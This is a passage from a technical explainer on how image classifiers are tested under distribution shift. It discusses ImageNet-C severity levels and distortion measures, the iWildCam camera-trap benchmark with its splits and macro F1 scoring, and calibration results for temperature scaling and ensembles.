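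The same level can also mean a different strength of distortion in different software. The Fraunhofer researchers compared ImageNet-C's Gaussian blur with a function of the same name from a collection of distortions for image-quality research, and found that the five levels did not match. They report that level 3 can be barely measurable in one of the collections they tested and severe in another.

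### The saved files and the code

In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) measured some of the same corruption types on the official ImageNet-C files, using 500 photos. Their PSNR values for fog, motion blur and JPEG compression are within 1 dB of the Fraunhofer values at every level. Their values for Gaussian noise are 2.2 to 2.8 dB higher, so the squared error in the official files is 40 to 47% lower.

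The file format is probably the reason. The JPEG compression used to save ImageNet-C smooths away some fine noise, whereas CIFAR-10-C comes as uncompressed arrays, as *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) points out. If this explanation is right, noise with standard deviation σ should give CIFAR-10-C images a PSNR of −20 log₁₀ σ, or slightly more because pixels cannot go beyond black or white. For its noise settings, this formula predicts 28.0 dB at level 1 and 20.0 dB at level 5, and Zhang and colleagues measured 28.1 and 20.3. The agreement is also good evidence that YAMLE's noise settings for small images are the original ones.

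A researcher who regenerates the Gaussian noise images is therefore testing on harsher images than one who downloads the files, though both will report the same severity level. Other software details can matter too. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, offers a regenerated version of ImageNet-C, and its release notes list fixes to the order of cropping and resizing and to the file encoding.

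### Why elastic transformation runs backwards

Elastic transformation does more damage at levels 1 and 2 than at any higher level, as measured by PSNR. It first stretches and slants the whole photo by moving three anchor points at random, then shifts each pixel according to a random pattern of ripples. The ripples have a strength and a smoothing width, and the width determines how quickly they change across the photo.

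On a photo 224 pixels wide, the settings work out as follows.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest shift of an anchor point, in pixels | 22 | 45 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Smoothing width of the ripples, in pixels | 157 | 18 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Typical ripple, in pixels | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2 |

Levels 1 and 2 mostly move the picture as a whole. At level 1 the smoothing width is so large that the ripple shifts every part of the picture nearly equally, by about one pixel. PSNR compares pixels at the same position, so a photo shifted sideways scores very poorly even if every detail is intact. Levels 3 to 5 leave the frame almost in place but displace pixels in directions that change every few pixels, which breaks up edges and texture.

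The PSNR values don't show which of these is harder for a classifier. Standard training already uses random crops, so a network has probably seen many photos with the object off-centre and far fewer with distorted texture. Some classifiers may well do worse at level 5 than at level 1, despite the PSNR values. Even so, a plot of accuracy or calibration against severity for this type combines two different kinds of damage, and a bend between levels 2 and 3 may be due to the settings alone.

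### Why distortion is not difficulty

PSNR can be a poor predictor of difficulty. Brightness has a lower PSNR than Gaussian noise at all five levels, so it changes the pixels more, yet AlexNet misclassified 56.5% of the brightened images and 88.6% of the noisy ones. A change in brightness shifts neighbouring pixels by similar amounts and leaves most outlines in place, while noise shifts each pixel independently. This difference in pattern doesn't affect PSNR, which depends only on the size of the changes.

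Zhang and colleagues found the same mismatch with newer classifiers called concept bottleneck models, which first score an image on a list of named concepts and then predict a class from those scores. At level 5, covering part of the photo with a patch gave a PSNR of 11.8 dB, and one of their models still classified 47% of images correctly. Gaussian noise gave a better PSNR, 13.4 dB, but the same model's accuracy fell to 5%.

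LPIPS takes more account of pattern, but it depends on one network's features, and another classifier may rely on different ones. The Fraunhofer researchers call their measurements "descriptive rather than predictive" and warn against using them as a proxy for difficulty.

No single ranking by difficulty would hold for both people and networks. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) tested 15 people and several networks on blurred and noisy photos. People's accuracy fell faster with blur than with noise, while the networks' accuracy fell faster with noise. The study is small and its networks are old, so the pattern may not hold for current models, but it shows that a scale matched to human vision won't necessarily suit a classifier.

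### Whether the label survives at level 5

The creators of *SwordBench* leave out level 5 because, in their view, the damage there often hides the object.

Checking this with people is difficult because few can tell ImageNet's many dog breeds apart, even in clean photos. Li and colleagues therefore used 16 broad classes in LAION-C. Corruption can also hide the details that separate similar classes, so that a viewer can still see a dog through the snow but can't tell which kind of terrier it is.

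The results of strong models give some indirect evidence of how much information level 5 images retain. If DINOv3's score of 19.6 is an mCE, its average error over all levels is about 16%, compared with 11.6% on clean photos. Even if its error at levels 1 to 4 were no higher than on clean photos, its error at level 5 would average about a third. The lower levels must cause some extra errors, so the true figure is probably smaller. At least two-thirds of level 5 images therefore still contain enough information for a machine to classify them correctly.

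This estimate is an average over 15 corruption types, some of which may be much worse than others. A model can also classify an image correctly from the background when the object is no longer visible. Even so, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that level 5 images are mostly unrecognisable. I would treat excluding level 5 as a cautious choice for some types more than a necessity for all.

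The contrast corruption can make a classifier fail even though much of the picture remains. At level 5, the function squeezes each colour channel into about 13 of its 256 possible values. The photo looks almost uniformly grey, but stretching the values back out would recover a coarse version of it.

A hidden object is less of a problem for tests of uncertainty than for tests of accuracy. If nothing in the image distinguishes two species, a classifier can't reliably pick the right one, but it can give each a probability of 0.5, which would be calibrated. High confidence on such an image is a fault even if the prediction is correct. When level 5 hides the object this way, low accuracy may be close to the best possible.

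### Setting levels by measurement

Zhang and colleagues tried to give new corruptions severity levels comparable to ImageNet-C's. They took four types from the official files and added six that imitate faulty sensors and lost data, such as dead pixels and missing rows. Before testing any model, they measured PSNR and SSIM on 500 photos per dataset. SSIM compares local patterns of light and dark, and equals 1 for identical photos. They required the damage to increase with every level, from a PSNR near 25 dB and a high SSIM at level 1 to 12–14 dB and an SSIM of 0.30–0.40 at level 5.

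The six new types match the target much better on PSNR than on SSIM. At level 5, their PSNR is between 11.4 and 12.8 dB, but their SSIM ranges from far below the target (0.14 for salt-and-pepper noise) to far above it (0.67 for patch masking). This is probably unavoidable, since a patch wipes out one region and leaves the rest untouched, while scattered noise disturbs the pattern everywhere. Zhang and colleagues accept that levels are comparable only within a corruption type, and that their types are often harsher than the official ones at level 5.

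SSIM values are also hard to compare between studies. For Gaussian noise at level 5, Zhang and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.17, and the Fraunhofer figure is equivalent to 0.93. The PSNR values differ too little to explain this gap, so the two groups almost certainly calculated SSIM differently.

Another approach is to set the levels by how hard the images are for a chosen viewer, as Mintun and colleagues did for ImageNet-C-bar and Li and colleagues did for the top level of LAION-C. This measures difficulty directly, but the scale then depends on the viewer, and the corruption types will again be unequally hard for a classifier with different weaknesses.

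The Fraunhofer researchers keep the original levels and publish the measured distortion beside them, so older results remain usable. Their measurements also give a curve of distortion against level for each corruption type, which a researcher can use to choose settings that produce equal distortion.

Researchers can also set the strength of a corruption directly instead of choosing a level. The code for Google's 2019 benchmark of uncertainty estimates, also hosted on GitVerse, accepts either a level from 1 to 5 or a corruption value. A researcher could raise the noise from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.01 to find the value at which a model's confidence stops being reliable. That value is a standard deviation, so an engineer can compare it with the noise of an actual camera. However, the results are not directly comparable with published ones, and the experiment needs many more images.

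### Reading uncertainty results by level

A curve of calibration error or coverage against severity is easiest to interpret within a single corruption type. For most types the levels are in the right order, so the curve can show that a model became more overconfident as the noise increased. The slope means little because it also depends on the size of the steps between levels. For example, contrast falls from 20% to 10% between levels 3 and 4, so a sudden rise in calibration error there could reflect the size of that step as much as any breaking point in the model. Plotting the results against the corruption setting, such as the contrast percentage, or against measured distortion avoids some of this problem.

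Adjacent levels can also be almost identical. For motion blur in CIFAR-10-C, Zhang and colleagues measured the same PSNR (22.7 dB) and SSIM (0.79) at levels 3 and 4. Both levels use the same blur width, and level 4 only extends the blur into a region where its weight is already close to zero. A flat curve between these two levels is therefore not evidence that the model is stable.

Averages over corruption types at one level are harder to use, because they combine small shifts with very large ones. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) tested prediction sets with a threshold fixed on clean images. At level 5, the sets contained the true label for 74.6% of brightened images, 22.9% of defocused ones and 5.3% of those with reduced contrast. The average, 34%, is more than 10 points from each of these figures. Coverage was also higher for brightness at level 5 than for defocus blur (50.0%) or contrast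 (60.0%) at level 3. Two methods with the same average could fail on different types, so choosing between them requires the separate figures.

The levels also don't reflect how often such damage occurs in use. ImageNet-C has equal numbers of images at each level, so a plain average over levels weights them equally. The invented classifier from the previous section had error rates in fog of 40%, 52%, 64%, 76% and 88%, which average 64%. If half of the foggy photos at some site were at level 1, and 25%, 15%, 7% and 3% were at levels 2 to 5, its error there would be about 51%. Calibration error and coverage also change with the mix, so a forecast for a particular camera needs an estimate of how often each kind and severity of damage occurs in its images.

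## How iWildCam is made and what changes between cameras

A camera trap is a camera left at one spot in the wild and triggered by heat or movement. Ecologists use the photos to study which species live in an area, how many animals there are and how they behave. One project can involve hundreds of cameras, and experts must sort the photos by species. *The iWildCam 2020 Competition Dataset* (Beery, Cole and Gjoka, 2020) calls this sorting a major bottleneck.

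An image classifier could do much of the sorting, but it needs labelled photos for training, and a newly installed camera has none. Ecologists therefore want to train a classifier on photos from existing cameras and use it on photos from new ones. Most early studies tested their classifiers at the same locations they had trained on, so their results gave little indication of how well a classifier would work at a new location.

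### The 2018 experiment on new locations

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how much accuracy classifiers lose at new camera locations. They used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, covering 15 animal classes plus empty frames. They trained on photos from even-numbered days at ten locations, then tested on odd-numbered days at the same ten locations and on nine locations absent from training. They alternated days because splitting the photos at a single date would have added seasonal changes in vegetation and wildlife.

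The table gives the error rates with empty frames left out.

| Input to the classifier | Error at training locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photo | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Photo cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping removes most of the background and cuts the gap in error between old and new locations from 22 points to 11. The background probably causes much of the gap, although a crop also shows the animal at a larger size, which helps at every location. Even with crops, the error more than doubles at new locations. The mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so Beery and her co-authors doubted that species frequencies explained the gap.

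Adding more photos from the same cameras did little to improve accuracy at new locations. Accuracy there was 80.6% after training on a quarter of the cropped images from each training location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Lines fitted to the results suggest that a class needed about 10,000 training examples to reach the error rate at new locations that 500 examples gave at familiar ones. The lines follow the data only loosely, so this twenty-fold difference is rough.

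Performance fell less at new cameras for finding animals than for naming them. A detector, which draws boxes around animals, scored about 77 out of 100 on a standard measure at training locations and 71 at new ones. When it could use several photos of the same event, it scored about 85 at both.

The paper also shows two confident mistakes at new locations. The classifier labeled a bobcat as a cat in three successive photos, with a mean confidence of 0.82, and another bobcat as a raccoon, with a confidence of 0.84. These failures were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

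### From the competitions to WILDS

The 2018 images became the basis of an annual competition called iWildCam, in which the test cameras always differ from the training cameras. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) added photos from Idaho. The 2020 competition switched to photos from the Wildlife Conservation Society and covered 276 species at 552 locations in 12 countries. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (Beery, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) changed the task to counting animals and removed corrupted, mislabelled and ambiguous photos from the 2020 data.

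Koh and colleagues built the WILDS version from the 2020 competition's training data, because the competition's organisers wanted to keep the test labels secret for later use. They also applied the 2021 corrections. Despite its name, iWildCam2020-WILDS is nearly identical to the 2021 training set. Both cover 323 locations, but WILDS has 203,029 photos and the 2021 set has 203,314. The 285 extra photos probably belonged to classes that Koh and colleagues removed because they were missing from the training cameras.

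Research on uncertainty mostly uses the WILDS version or a similar split by camera. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), for example, uses separate groups of cameras for training, validation and testing. It also runs a second test with artificially altered class frequencies. Competition scores and WILDS scores are not comparable because the test photos differ.

### The five sets of photos

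Koh and colleagues randomly divided the cameras into three groups. They then split the photos from the largest group by date into a training set and two in-distribution (ID) sets. The other two groups became the out-of-distribution (OOD) sets.

| Set | Cameras | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 243 | 129,809 |
| ID validation | Training cameras, on other days | 7,314 |
| ID test | Training cameras, on other days | 8,154 |
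| OOD validation | 32 new cameras | 14,961 |
| OOD test | 48 new cameras | 42,791 |

iWildCam has 182 classes, one of which is "empty". Researchers use the OOD validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate, so only the OOD test cameras are entirely new to the finished model.

Because iWildCam's cameras are divided at random, a test camera can be in the same country as many of the training cameras, perhaps in the same forest. The benchmark therefore tests a move to a new camera more than a move to a new part of the world. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a benchmark of night photos from Japan, holds out whole regions instead. Its classifiers did badly in one region, Wakayama, and most of the performance gap remained with each of the four pretrained or fine-tuned networks the researchers used. Three training methods designed for new domains did not remove it either.

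WILDS is also easier than real use in that every species in its test photos appears in the training photos. In the field, a new camera may record an animal that the classifier has no label for.

### Bursts, rare species and wrong labels

When triggered, a camera trap usually takes a short burst of photos, about one per second. Koh and colleagues keep each burst within a single data split, because otherwise the test set could contain near-copies of training photos.

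WILDS scores each photo separately, but experts often label the photos in a burst together. A biologist who cannot identify a blurred animal will look for a clearer photo in the same burst (Beery et al., 2018). The classifier may therefore have to identify an animal from a photo that an expert could not have labelled without seeing the rest of the burst.

Bursts also lead to wrong labels. Some ecologists label each photo separately, while others label every photo in a burst with the animal's species, even if the animal has left the frame by the second photo. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) ran a detector over photos from LILA, the public archive that also hosts the Wildlife Conservation Society's images. Many photos labelled with a species turned out to be empty, mainly because the whole burst had been given one label.

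Koh and colleagues describe the WILDS labels as somewhat noisy but give no error rate. The organisers of the 2019 competition estimated that up to 5% of labels were wrong for the older images from the American Southwest. Errors on this scale would distort a calibration test. If a classifier identified every photo correctly with 99% confidence but 5% of the labels were wrong, its measured accuracy would be 95%, and it would look overconfident by four percentage points. Koh and colleagues point out that the noise affects the ID and OOD sets equally, so it should not create a gap between them. That is reasonable on average, but a small group of cameras from one project could still have more wrong labels than most.

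The classes are very unequal in size. Empty frames make up 34% of the photos, the ocellated turkey 8% and the great curassow, another large bird, 6%. The ten most common classes account for 69% of the dataset. The other 172 average about 370 photos each across all five sets, and many have far fewer.

### What differs between two cameras

Lighting differs between cameras, as do the scenery and the angle, since some cameras use infrared at night and others use a white flash. The animals may be far away, half hidden by a bush, or so close that only a flank is visible. The species also differ. In *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) found between 1 and 24 classes at each of the 323 cameras, with fewer than five at half of them.

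With so few classes per camera, the background is a strong clue to the label. If a training camera photographs almost nothing but curassows, a network can lower its training loss by associating that camera's trees with curassows. This shortcut still works in the ID test, which uses the same cameras, but at a new camera it stops helping or causes errors. Koh and colleagues think this kind of overfitting may explain the drop in performance.

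The shift between cameras is a mixture of covariate shift and label shift. It is not pure label shift, because an ocelot in infrared against bare rock looks different from an ocelot in daylight among leaves. Nor is it pure covariate shift, since the correct probabilities for a dark, blurred photo depend on which animals live nearby, and the same image could therefore have different correct probabilities at two cameras.

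Researchers cannot set the size of the shift in advance, as Irie and colleagues note, so iWildCam has no equivalent of ImageNet-C's severity levels. The 2018 study came closer to isolating the effect of the surroundings than iWildCam does, because its cameras were all in one region and its two test sets had a similar mix of species.

### Macro F1 and the 2021 baseline

Because so many photos are empty, average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a classifier recognises rare animals. WILDS therefore uses macro F1 as its main score. For each class k, count the true positives (photos of k labelled k), the false positives (other photos labelled k) and the false negatives (photos of k labelled as something else). Then

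$$F1_k = \frac{2\,TP_k}{2\,TP_k + FP_k + FN_k}, \qquad \text{macro F1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F1_k$$

where K is the number of classes present in the test set. A species with ten photos counts as much as one with ten thousand.

In a hypothetical test set of 900 empty frames, 90 deer and 10 ocelots, a classifier labels the empty frames and the deer correctly but calls every ocelot a deer. Its accuracy is 99%, but its macro F1 is only 0.65, the mean of its F1 scores for empty frames (1), deer (0.95) and ocelots (0).

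The same example shows how averaging an uncertainty measure over all photos can hide a failure. If the classifier's confidence is 0.99 on every photo, it equals the overall accuracy, so the expected calibration error is zero even though the classifier is wrong about every ocelot. Prediction sets can fail in the same way, since 90% coverage over all photos is possible even if the sets for a rare species never contain the right label. Measuring calibration separately for each species would reveal the problem, but many rare species have too few test photos for a stable estimate.

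In 2021, Koh and colleagues reported these results for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained in the ordinary way on iWildCam.

| Set | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ID validation | 48.8 | 82.5% |
| ID test | 47.0 | 75.7% |
| OOD validation | 37.4 | 62.7% |
| OOD test | 31.0 | 71.6% |

Macro F1 falls by 16.0 points from the ID test to the OOD test, while accuracy falls by only 4.1. Accuracy depends mostly on empty frames and a few common animals, so it can change little even when the classifier gets much worse at recognising many less common species.

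The special training methods of the time helped little. CORAL, which trains a network to produce similar features for all cameras, reached a macro F1 of 32.8 on the OOD test. Group DRO, which concentrates on the camera with the highest loss, reached 23.9. Koh and colleagues also reweighted the training photos so that every class counted equally, which lowered the score to 26.2.

Accuracy on the OOD validation cameras was 62.7%, almost nine points lower than on the OOD test cameras, but macro F1 was more than six points higher. Koh and colleagues attribute these differences partly to the validation cameras having fewer empty frames and partly to the two sets containing different species. Both groups of cameras were chosen at random, so a different draw could have made the measured loss of accuracy three times as large, or perhaps made it disappear.

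This also complicates choosing a model. Irie and colleagues saved two versions of the same network during training, one with the best accuracy on the OOD validation cameras and one with the best macro F1. The first was 2.5 points more accurate on those cameras (66.6% against 64.1%) but slightly less accurate on the OOD test cameras (68.6% against 69.0%). A confidence correction tuned on the 32 validation cameras could likewise improve results there but not on the test cameras.

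Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the shift may not explain all of the 16-point gap in macro F1, because the ID and OOD scores come from different photos. A later result suggests that the OOD test is not simply harder. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) list scores for CLIP, a network that matches images to text. Before any training on iWildCam, when both sets of cameras are equally new to it, CLIP scores 8.7 on the ID test and 11.0 on the OOD test. These scores are too low to be strong evidence, but they fit the view that unfamiliar cameras cause most of the gap.

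### Why 42,791 photos are fewer than they seem

Photos from one camera are not independent, because they share a background and often show the same few animals under the same light. If a classifier mistakes one tapir for a peccary, it will probably repeat the mistake in the rest of the burst and on the tapir's next visit.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. With n photos in equal groups of m per camera, and a correlation of ρ between the outcomes for two photos from the same camera, the data are worth about as much as

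$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent photos. The OOD test set has about 891 photos per camera. If ρ were 0.1, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 42,791 photos would be worth about 475 independent ones. The 95% margin of error on an accuracy of 71.6% would then be about 4.1 points either way, compared with 0.4 if the photos were independent. A margin of 4.1 points is as large as the whole drop in accuracy from the ID test to the OOD test.

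The number of photos per camera in iWildCam ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194. If the camera with the most photos were in the out-of-distribution (OOD) test set, it would supply a fifth of that set's photos.

Error bars in WILDS papers usually show how much a result varies when the same network is retrained, not how much it would vary with a different set of 48 cameras. Koh and colleagues, for example, report the standard deviation over three training runs, which is 2.5 points for accuracy on the OOD test set and 0.3 on the ID test set.

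A cluster bootstrap estimates the second quantity. A researcher draws 48 cameras at random from the 48 in the OOD test set, allowing repeats, keeps all the photos from each camera drawn, and recalculates the score. Repeating this thousands of times gives a range of plausible scores. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), which tests a classifier for African wildlife, calculates its confidence intervals this way. The method suits accuracy better than macro F1, because a species that appears at only one camera will be missing from many of the draws. Even without resampling, macro F1 can depend heavily on a few photos. If one of 100 species in a test set appears in only one photo, that photo can change the score by a full point.

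### Current scores

The highest published macro F1 on the OOD test appears to be 52.0, from *AutoFT* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, January 2024). Some of the earlier results listed in that paper are shown here with the 2021 baseline.

| Training method | Network | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2021 baseline | ResNet-50 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Copy-Paste | ResNet-50 | 50.2 | 36.5 |
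| Standard | Large vision transformer | 55.8 | 41.4 |
| Model Soups | Large vision transformer | 57.6 | 43.3 |
| FLYP | Large CLIP, high resolution | 59.9 | 46.0 |
| AutoFT | Large CLIP, high resolution | 63.5 | 52.0 |

Copy-Paste trains on animals pasted onto backgrounds from other cameras. Model Soups combines more than 70 fine-tuned models, and FLYP fine-tunes CLIP with the same image-and-text objective used to pretrain it. AutoFT searches for an objective by trying 500 short training runs, each with a different weighting of nine loss terms, and keeps the weighting that does best on 1,000 labelled photos from the OOD validation cameras. In a test with a smaller CLIP network, choosing the weighting on ID validation photos instead lowered the OOD score from 38.3 to 35.8.

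Most of the progress seems to come from larger pretrained networks and higher-resolution images. With the smaller CLIP network, AutoFT scored 39.3 after its weights were averaged with those of the original network, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 35.0. Using the larger network and higher-resolution images raised AutoFT's score by nearly 13 more points.

The best recent results on the smaller network are about the same as AutoFT's. Morelli and colleagues discourage the network from using visual features that the original CLIP did not use for the same photo. This gives an OOD score of 38.1, compared with 37.1 for StarFT, a 2025 method, but scores vary by 1.6 points between training runs. Stronger pretrained networks, including DINOv3, have appeared since AutoFT, so a score above 52.0 is probably now possible.

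Papers that use other measures or simpler set-ups can misrepresent the state of the art. *Efficient Mixture of Geographical Species for On Device Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) lists FLYP at 76.2 on the OOD test, which is almost certainly accuracy, since FLYP's macro F1 is 46.0. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) also reports only accuracy. In *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026), the most accurate method classifies 61.7% of the photos correctly, but the method with the best macro F1 (14.7) has an accuracy of 54.1%. Both methods score well below the 2021 baseline, so their results are useful only for comparisons within that paper. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) follows the official WILDS split but states that results from its lighter set-up should not be compared with the leaderboard.

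Animal detectors can also improve results. Koh and colleagues left MegaDetector, a widely used detector for camera traps, out of their baselines because its training data are not public, which makes controlled experiments difficult. They accept leaderboard entries that use it but mark them separately. The competitions allowed it, and according to *PuTR-CouT* (2026), the top entries in 2021 combined predictions from the whole photo with predictions from a crop around the animal. *PuTR-CouT* does the same and gives the crops 70% of the weight. *GreenCrossingAI* (2025) cites a study by Gadot and colleagues in which removing the background halved the error at new locations.

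Systems built for field use can score much higher than models do on iWildCam. The African classifier in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* uses MegaDetector to find each animal before classifying it. On photos from outside its training data, it reached 90.1% accuracy (95% interval 89.4% to 90.8%) and a macro F1 of 0.902, with similar accuracy in desert, savanna and woodland. The detector missed the animal in 1.6% of photos. The result shows that a classifier can work well on new cameras when its task is narrower, but not how much a detector would help on iWildCam, which has different photos and species.

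## Calibration on shifted images

To test a classifier's confidence under shift, researchers train it on clean images and use clean held-out images to fit any correction to its confidence. They then run it on every corruption type at every severity level without changing either the classifier or the correction, because someone who receives foggy photos in practice rarely has labels for them.

The usual plot shows accuracy, expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) and the Brier score at each severity level. A box at each level covers the middle half of the values across corruption types, and its whiskers extend to the lowest and highest values. An average alone would hide the large differences between types, since the same level can mean very different amounts of damage.

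### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues established this protocol. They trained 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet and tested them on 80 sets of corrupted photos, with 16 corruption types (the standard 15 and apparently Gaussian blur) at five severity levels each. They ran the same test on CIFAR-10 with 20-layer networks.

The table gives their ImageNet results. The quartiles are computed over the corrupted sets from all severity levels together.

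| Method | Source of the probabilities | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile | Brier score, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | One network, uncorrected | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | One network, with logits divided by a fitted number | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% | 0.726 |
| Dropout | Average of 128 runs of one network, with random units switched off | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% | 0.754 |
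| Last-layer dropout | The same, but only just before the last layer | 3.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 0.723 |
| Last-layer variational inference | Average over last-layer weights drawn from a learned distribution | 6.5% | 10.6% | 14.8% | 0.766 |
| Ensemble | Average of ten separately trained networks | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% | 0.667 |

Ensembles did best by a wide margin. Their upper quartile is slightly below the lower quartile of the uncorrected network. Dropout comes second on ECE, but its median Brier score is worse than that of the uncorrected network, probably because it cost some accuracy. (These Brier scores are evidently not divided by the number of classes.)

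Ovadia and colleagues write that the last-layer methods did worse than the uncorrected network on shifted images. Their CIFAR-10 results fit that, but on ImageNet last-layer dropout clearly had a lower ECE than the uncorrected network. They also tried variational inference on the whole network, which learns a distribution for every weight instead of a single value. It was the most robust method on digits and had a median ECE of 6.4% on CIFAR-10, against 12.7% for softmax, but they found it difficult to get working on ImageNet.

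The CIFAR-10 results also show why a test on clean or lightly damaged images can favour the wrong method. At the lower quartile, temperature scaling had an ECE of 2.2% and the ensemble 3.1%. At the upper quartile the ensemble did better, with 11.0% against 18.0% for temperature scaling.

### Why one temperature is not enough

Temperature scaling replaces the softmax formula with

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

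where the temperature T is the value that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out images. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. For the photo with scores of 2 for deer, 1 for cattle and 0 for dog, T = 2 lowers the confidence in deer from 0.665 to 0.506.

An invented two-class model shows how temperature scaling can fail under shift. On every clean image, its top score is 4 above the other, so its confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.98. If it is right 88% of the time, the correct temperature is T = 2, because halving the lead to 2 gives a confidence of 0.88. If noise then shrinks the lead to 3 and lowers accuracy to 62%, confidence is 0.95 without scaling and 0.82 with T = 2, which is still 20 percentage points too high. The noisy images need T = 6, but one could not have found this value from the clean data.

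The ImageNet table has the same pattern. Temperature scaling lowered the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of ECE by 2.6, 3.0 and 3.5 points. The reduction grew by only 0.9 points from the lower to the upper quartile, while the uncorrected ECE nearly tripled.

A fixed temperature can even worsen calibration. When Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift in advertising data by randomly replacing category codes, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%.

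### Why ensembles did better

An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks that differ in their random starting weights. Its confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members:

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,k} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k\, p_{m,k}$$

Here M is the number of networks and p with subscripts m and k is the probability that network m gives class k. The two sides are equal only if all the networks share a top class. Suppose that for a blurred photo, one network gives deer 0.9 and dog 0.1, and another gives deer 0.3 and dog 0.7. Their confidences average 0.8, but the ensemble's confidence is 0.6.

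On clean photos the networks mostly agree, so averaging their predictions changes little. On damaged photos they disagree more often, so averaging lowers confidence without any fitting to damaged photos. A fixed temperature does not make this adjustment. Averaging only partly solves the problem, because networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake. The ensemble's ECE also rose with severity, but more slowly.

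Size alone does not seem to be the reason. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single CIFAR-10 networks, and the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and heavy corruption.

An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the computation and storage of one network, both in training and in use. Most of the gain came from the first five networks. On CIFAR-10, larger ensembles of up to 50 were still slightly better, but five is a reasonable compromise.

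### Newer architectures

The 2019 results for ImageNet-C all come from one architecture. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) published measurements for 180 models from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They fitted each temperature on 10,000 clean ImageNet photos and tested on the other 40,000. They also excluded the corrupted versions of the first 10,000 from the ImageNet-C test, so no photo was used for both fitting and testing.

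Calibration error still tended to grow with severity. With or without temperature scaling, it grew more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixer (a network without convolutions or attention) than for the other families. In the best families, calibration error changed much less than classification error. Minderer and colleagues conclude that for such models the loss of accuracy probably matters more in practice than the loss of calibration.

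Model size had opposite effects on calibration for clean and corrupted photos. On clean photos, the larger of two vision transformers was more accurate but less well calibrated, with an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%, compared with 19.4% and 1.0% for the smaller. Under heavy corruption, the larger models in most families were better calibrated.

They suspect that architecture is a major cause of the differences between families, mostly because other explanations failed. They compared convolutional networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and for one of these networks the ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%, respectively. This is suggestive but not a controlled test of architecture, since the families also differ in how they were trained. The comparison of pretraining sets used clean photos, so it provides little evidence about how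 pretraining affects calibration under shift.

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration on clean data does not usually carry over to shifted data. Minderer and colleagues later found that it largely does, including on three collections of unaltered images: newly gathered ImageNet-style photos, drawings and other renditions, and photos chosen because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong. The findings are compatible because Ovadia and colleagues compared different corrections applied to the same kind of network, while Minderer and colleagues compared different networks.

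In one group of convolutional networks, Minderer and colleagues found that the number of bins determined whether more accurate models had higher or lower ECE, because the noise from small bins inflates ECE more for less accurate models. They used 100 bins with equal numbers of images and checked their conclusions against the Brier score.

### Models that start out underconfident

Minderer and colleagues also calculated the best temperature for each model at each severity level. Most models were slightly overconfident on clean photos and needed a higher temperature as the corruption got worse. The exception was the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family, which was underconfident on clean photos. Its ECE improved as severity rose, because the shift toward overconfidence offset its initial underconfidence.

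The likely cause is label smoothing, which trains the network to be less sure by moving a little of the target probability from the correct class to all the others. Among networks trained with different amounts of smoothing, the best amount depended on the severity level. After temperature scaling on clean photos, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level.

A low ECE at one severity level may mean that the model's confidence changes in line with its accuracy, or just that its confidence is low enough to match its accuracy at that level. Distinguishing between the two requires results at several levels, including clean images.

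### Recalibrating on corrupted images

If the temperature is wrong because the calibration photos are too clean, one remedy is to corrupt them. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) do this in two ways in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*. In the first, they apply one known corruption to labelled calibration photos at several strengths, making one calibration set per strength, and fit a temperature to each set. For each batch of unlabelled test images, they calculate the model's mean confidence, find the calibration set with the closest mean confidence, and use that set's temperature.

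In one example, the test images have an elastic transformation at level 2, and the six calibration sets have increasing levels of pixelation. The fourth set's mean confidence was closest to that of the test images, and its temperature gave the lowest calibration error. The method needs no labels for the test images and no access to the network's internals, but it needs a batch of images with roughly the same shift.

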